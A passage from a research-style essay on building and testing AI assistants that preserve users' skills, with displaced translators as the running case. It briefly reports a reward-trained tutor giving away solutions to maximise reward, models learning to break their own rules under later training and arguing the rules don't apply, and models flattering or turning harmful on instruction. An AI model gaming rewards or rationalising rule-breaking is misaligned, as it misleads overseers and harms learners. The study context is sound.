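where s is the text so far, a is the next piece the person writes, and F is the text that eventually follows. I, the *mutual information*, is how much knowing a would tell you about F. If the next piece is obvious, writing it yourself has little effect on the outcome. The assistant should therefore write the obvious parts and stop where the person has a real choice to make.

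To train it, Ellis and colleagues took programs that had already been written and cut them off at random points. From each point, they had the assistant learn to continue for the largest number of tokens i that satisfied

−log p(next i tokens | s) < η

where p is the probability a language model gives to that continuation and η is a threshold. With logarithms to base 2 and η = 4, the continuation must have at least about a 1 in 16 chance. If every token had a 90% chance, the assistant would write 26 of them before stopping. A single token with a 5% chance would stop it at once.

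Eighteen people tried this empowering assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they preferred the empowering one. They accepted only 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the ordinary one's. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with the ordinary one's 333.

Such an assistant might work well for an experienced translator. It would fill in the standard warnings and leave her the ambiguous instruction, where her time is most useful. But when she wants a whole chapter by Friday, it would stop at every difficult passage. It would suit the recruit badly, because beginners learn from the routine sentences it would take away. The method also measures what people can do while they have the assistant. Ellis and colleagues didn't test whether anyone became better at programming on their own, and a user could gain much of this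 kind of power while losing a skill.

A developer would also have to decide whose power the assistant should increase. If the user is the agency's manager, increasing the manager's power may mean that the manager needs fewer translators.

### Training a tutor

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a language model as a tutor through conversations with a student played by another model. After each conversation about a maths problem, the student tried the problem several times. The tutor's reward was the share of correct answers, minus a penalty if other models judged that the tutor had given away the solution or taught badly.

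With no penalty, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With a penalty of 0.75, success rose by 25.3 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 10.6%. The student could still see the conversation while it tried the problem, so copying may account for much of the larger gain.

In a newer version, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, made copying harder by testing the simulated student on a similar problem it hadn't seen, with access to its own notes but not to anything the tutor had said. A small tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, because doing so didn't lower its reward. With a separate penalty for giving it away, the figure was 31%. The student gained about the same amount either way, so its test score alone couldn't distinguish good teaching from giving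 away the solution.

As an unwanted effect of training, the share of the tutor's turns that asked the student to work independently fell to zero. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so it ended before withdrawing help, an essential part of scaffolding, could show any benefit. A developer would have to train the tutor over a series of problems and count it as a success when a user could write her third script alone.

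The students in both studies were language models. Unlike them, human learners can get bored, miss deadlines or switch to another company's assistant. They also decide how much help to ask for, as Maier and colleagues stress.

An ordinary assistant trained this way would teach everyone, including the translator who pastes in a chapter. Google's LearnLM avoids this. According to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), it learned from human preferences to follow teaching instructions that come with the conversation. A model trained like this could teach only when asked, as the study modes do. Withholding the solution isn't enough, though. In tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, two versions of LearnLM gave away the solution in under 3% of conversations but raised the student's success rate by only 1.5 and 4.3 points.

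### Training a character from a written document

Developers can also train an assistant on the written rule itself. Companies call this *character training* and publish few details, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a complete method in *Open Character Training*.

"Open Character Training" describes a method that starts with about ten first-person statements of the character a model should have. A developer could turn the rule for displaced users into statements such as "I finish the work people ask me to finish, and I teach when they want to learn." A larger model is given the statements and answers many requests in that character, while the model in training answers the same requests without them. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the larger model's and less likely to give answers like its original ones. Finally, the model writes 10,000 reflections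 on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and is trained on both.

Maiya and colleagues tried this on three small models with 11 characters, including a sarcastic one and one devoted to human flourishing. When they told the models to drop any role-play, the trained characters generally persisted better than characters created by instructions alone. The models also did about as well as before on general tests, except when the character was malicious.

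These tests measured how the models talked rather than what happened to their users. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the characters declined in different styles. For this behaviour, what the assistant does matters more than its style. It could learn to sound respectful of the translator's choices and still add a lesson to her chapter. A developer would probably need to train on pairs of similar requests, such as two requests for the same script, one from a user who wants to learn and one from a user with a deadline. Otherwise the model may learn to teach every user, including those who don't want to learn.

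Character training also doesn't stop later training from teaching the opposite, as Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. Their models learned to break their own rules when a later training stage rewarded it, and often generated arguments that the rules didn't apply. Adding reasons to the rules made little difference.

If a developer trained an assistant on the rule and then rewarded it for finishing programming tasks quickly, the assistant might go back to writing the translator's whole script when she had asked for a hint. To make the rule last, the developer would also have to change the later reward so that a finished script counts as a failure when the user wanted to write it herself.

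## How the behaviour could be tested

A developer that trained an assistant on the draft rule would still have to check how the assistant behaves. The easiest check is to score individual replies. Tests with simulated users can show whether the assistant follows the rule over many conversations, but only a trial with real people can show what happens to their skills and income.

### Scoring single replies

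*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. Another model, the *judge*, graded each reply by subtracting points from ten.

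In the learning tests, the user asks for help with something like a statistics problem and says they don't want to be told the answer. A reply loses seven points for giving the answer anyway, five for a method that leaves the user nothing to work out, and four for asking no guiding questions. The average score was 33.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 62%, and the best OpenAI model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. Models typically explained every step and then stated the answer, even though the user had asked them not to. Following that request should be easier than guessing which users want to learn when they haven't said so.

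A good reply to the translator would fail the same rubric. If she pastes in a chapter and gets it back finished, the reply loses seven points for giving the answer and four for asking no guiding questions, and scores zero. To test the draft rule, a developer could write new pairs of requests like those suggested for training, one from a learner and one from someone in a hurry, and count a pair as passed only if the assistant handled both correctly. An assistant that always teaches, or never does, would get half of the single requests right but none of the pairs.

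Anthropic's models scored highest overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, at 59.5%, compared with 42.5% for Google's, 30.3% for Meta's, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. But they came last at respecting unusual values, with 25.1%, while Meta's scored 56.2%. In those tests the user cared more about something like palindromes than about money, and a model lost points for steering them back towards the money. A model might likewise steer a translator towards a well-paid job when they would rather translate poetry unpaid.

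*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) covers more of a person's life, including relationships, finances, faith, and meaning and purpose. But more than three-quarters of its 1,229 questions have fixed answers, and those on meaning come from a standard set of philosophy questions, so a model can improve its score for meaning by knowing more academic philosophy. The best of 28 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100 overall and 66 for meaning.

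The same reply can also score differently on the two benchmarks. Hilliard and colleagues give the minimum score to a reply that defers or doesn't answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues want the assistant to leave important decisions to the user. If the translator asks whether she should give up translation and the assistant declines to decide for her, its reply could do well on the Sturgeon benchmark and get zero on the Hilliard benchmark.

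HumaneBench, from the organisation Building Humane Technology, has 800 scenarios and eight principles, one of which is enhancing human capabilities. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that all 15 models tested behaved acceptably on most criteria by default, but more than two-thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard people's well-being. An operator could give an assistant similar instructions, so a test of the draft rule should include an agency that tells its assistant to lie to translators about why it wants their explanations.

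Model judges make such tests affordable, but their grades are only moderately reliable. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with people's average score was 0.58, while an individual's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The judge was therefore closer to the average than a typical person was, but the graders were online workers, not teachers, and they disagreed too much to provide a firm standard. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between models and people also depends on the grading scale, and was highest on a 0-to-5 scale.

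### Six turns with a simulated user

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Another model played the user in conversations of up to six turns. The tests drew on 26 benchmarks, including adapted versions of the three above.

Learning and skill development was the weakest of 14 areas. The models showed the desired behaviour in 45.9% of conversations and avoided the undesired behaviour in 16.3%. The simulated users had a hidden goal of making the model fail, so these percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. In one conversation, a student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student pressed, it wrote the whole essay and called it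 "ready to paste in".

The judge matched the experts' majority view in 83.3% of the cases they checked, compared with about 50% expected by chance. But the experts often disagreed with each other. On four criteria that several of them assessed, pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, and they agreed least on whether a reply scaffolded learning. Before testing for scaffolding, a developer may need to get teachers and translators to agree on what counts as scaffolding.

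### A simulated translator over a year

Six turns are too few to show whether an assistant withdraws its help or mentions practice often enough to annoy the user. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, by one of HumaneBench's developers, describes a discussion about using simulated people to mimic a year of using an assistant.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give each simulated user a persona, a reason for seeking help, and "anchors", things to do at particular turns. In repeated runs of the same scenario, anchors reduced disagreement from 18.9% to 6.1% about which planned points came up. A developer could use the same parts to simulate a displaced translator who is 46 and has two months' savings, which she mentions only if the assistant asks. In March she says she would hate to lose her French. In May the agency cuts her rates. In September she considers dropping the last customer who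 pays her to translate by hand. Between these events she mostly pastes in chapters.

A developer could simulate a translator who uses the assistant from March to September, count how often the assistant brings up practice, and check whether in September it remembers what she said in March. The developer could also simulate a translator who is glad to stop translating, and a recruit who pastes in drafts without ever asking to learn.

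The test conversations need dates. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that ten mentions of poor mental health in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while one a week for ten weeks may show a growing problem. Language models are also poor at judging how much time has passed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated lives become less realistic the longer they run, and that personas can turn into stereotypes.

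Simulated users are also often too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 real people and found that they showed little realistic frustration and that assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. A simulated translator might patiently accept a lesson that would make a real one close the window. More detailed profiles seem to help. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated users realistic backgrounds and writing styles, and the simulated users' ratings of assistants then had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings in maths tutoring and document writing.

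The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *FIGS* (2026), a multi-turn test of flattery, failure rates for flattery barely changed when a different model played the user, but failure rates in another set of scenarios rose steeply with stronger simulators. A developer should therefore use several simulators. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that testing an assistant on simulators it hadn't trained with gave a better idea of how it would do with people.

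A model playing the translator couldn't show real skill loss, however well it played the part. It can translate as well after a year as on the first day, so the translator's skill would fall only if a programmer added a rule to lower it, and the result would depend on the rate the programmer guessed. A rule that removes 2% of her remaining skill each week without practice would leave her with 35% after a year, while one that removes 0.2% would leave her with 90%.

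*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) shows that such numbers can be artificial. It simulated a class of 20 students and tracked each one's "AI dependence". In two runs, with chatbots that blamed students or redirected them to real life, consulting the chatbot reduced a student's dependence to exactly zero, which is not how real habits change.

### A trial with three assistants

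*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes judging an assistant by whether its help changed what the user can do in future. This test requires following real users over a long period. Mitchell and colleagues list earlier chatbot trials that lasted three to twelve weeks, but these mostly measured feelings such as loneliness and attachment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes a lack of long-term evidence on how AI affects people's autonomy.

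A trial for displaced translators could recruit people who used to earn most of their income from translation and have lost at least half of that work. At the start, each would translate two pages without AI and look for planted mistakes in a machine draft. They would also write down what they want to still be able to do unaided. A computer would then randomly give each person one of three assistants, all built on the same model:

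- One does the work. It returns finished chapters and scripts without suggesting practice.
- One scaffolds. It asks the user to try first, gives hints and helps less over time, but hands over the whole result if she insists.
- One asks about goals first, then does the work or coaches her depending on her answers. It asks again every month, much like the check-ins that Sharma and colleagues suggest.

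After six months, everyone would repeat both tasks under supervision and without the assistant, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The manuals would be new but equally hard, and the graders wouldn't know who had used which assistant. Some randomly chosen participants could then do a paid week of unaided work and take another test, which would show how quickly lost speed comes back.

Researchers would also measure need satisfaction with a questionnaire, income from invoices and tax records, and time use with a phone diary. Six months after the trial, they would retest all participants' unassisted performance and ask them whether they regret how they used the assistant.

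Participants could still open a competitor's assistant, and many would. Researchers should record this but compare the groups as assigned, because people who abandon a scaffolding assistant probably differ from those who keep it. If 30% of the people assigned to the scaffolding assistant did all their work with a competitor's instead, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be measured as about 0.14, and the trial would need twice as many people to detect it.

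### How many people it needs

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small. A randomly chosen person from the better group would outscore one from the other group about 56% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it when comparing two groups, researchers need this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Halving the effect to 0.1 would quadruple the required sample size.

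If three assistants were equally good, testing all three pairs at the usual 5% threshold would still find at least one false difference about 12% of the time. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by three, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the required sample size to about 520. Some participants will also leave during a year-long study. If 30% do, researchers have to divide the required sample size by 0.7 to get the number to recruit.

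| Design | Needed at the end, per group | To recruit, per group |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 390 | 560 |
| Three comparisons | 520 | 750 |
| Three comparisons, using the test at the start | 270 | 380 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.7 between people's scores at the start and at the end. Researchers can then adjust for each translator's starting score, which reduces the number of people they need to recruit from 2,250 to about 1,140. This works for skill and income but not for regret, which nobody can measure in advance.

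Testing five outcomes for each of the three pairs would mean 15 comparisons, and with the same correction, about 710 people per group would have to finish. Naming one main outcome in advance, probably unassisted performance, and treating results on the others as less certain would require fewer participants.

Uneven dropout can bias the results however many people are recruited. If translators who hate being taught leave the scaffolding group, those who stay will be keener to learn, and the assistant will look better than it is. Researchers should therefore pay people for every test they take, even if they stopped using the assistant in the first week.

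### How the measures can mislead

A translator who can no longer work alone may be very satisfied with the assistant that lets her keep working, so a developer who picks the highest-rated assistant could pick the one that makes people most dependent. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which draws on more than 100,000 human comparisons of models, found that raters rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1. It also found that a model trained on their combined ratings would still learn to flatter.

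Skill scores have the opposite fault, because they would favour an assistant that refused to translate anything. Its users would probably translate best without help, but some would lose all their customers by missing deadlines. Researchers should report how many hours people spent on practice they hadn't asked for, and what they lost as a result. They should also compare each person's scores with the goals she wrote down at the start. If she wanted to leave translation and is now happily training as a nurse, slower translation isn't a failure.

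It is hard to tell from usage counts alone whether an assistant is helping. A user who gets help with forty manual chapters a month might have plenty of work, or might feel unable to write a page by herself. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which studies AI companions, points out that a limit based only on intensity of use would require someone to decide how much support is too much. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) suggests recording whether the user freely chose the help, whether her own goals shaped it, and whether she evaluated the result before using it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign. Researchers could count the changes she makes to each draft, though few changes might only mean that the draft was good. They shouldn't plant mistakes in her real work to see if she notices,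 because someone might follow a manual that still contains them.

The other measures need similar care. Income may fall because she chose shorter hours. A diary can show four hours in the garden without showing whether she enjoyed them. Her answers to the questionnaire on needs may reflect the assistant's praise, so researchers should compare her answers about competence with her test results. Regret can also mislead, because people adapt to what they have lost. Someone whose assistant kept asking about her goals may also be more aware of the ones she missed.

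### Privacy and consent

People who have just lost their livelihood may find it hard to refuse a paid study. The payment should cover their time without being so large that someone with two months' savings feels she has no choice. Participants should be able to leave at any point and keep what they have earned. Researchers should withdraw the assistant only for the tests and the paid week, since a translator who relies on it for her income could lose customers if she went without it for longer.

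A year of conversations can reveal far more than a participant expected when she signed the consent form. She might mention her husband's drinking or paste in a customer's confidential drawings, though neither of them has agreed to take part. Mitchell and colleagues recommend *dynamic consent*, in which researchers ask again as a study goes on. They also mention techniques that analyse conversations while revealing less about any one person. For this trial, it might be enough to keep usage counts and test results, and to store full conversations only for people who agree to that separately and can delete any conversation.

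Recording everything could also spoil the results. A translator who knows that researchers are reading may check drafts more carefully than usual, or avoid telling the assistant that she is struggling. The agency must never see the data, because it could use her test score to cut her rates.

Developers hold most of the long-term records of how people use assistants, so one of them would probably have to help with a trial. But that developer would have a stake in the result. A university could hold the data, publish the plan before the trial begins and report the findings whether or not the developer likes them.

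Some participants will become seriously distressed, whichever assistant they have. Researchers should tell participants at the start whether anyone reads the conversations as they happen, so that nobody assumes a person will notice a cry for help. They should also give them the number of someone they can call, and let an independent committee stop the trial if one group is doing much worse than the others.
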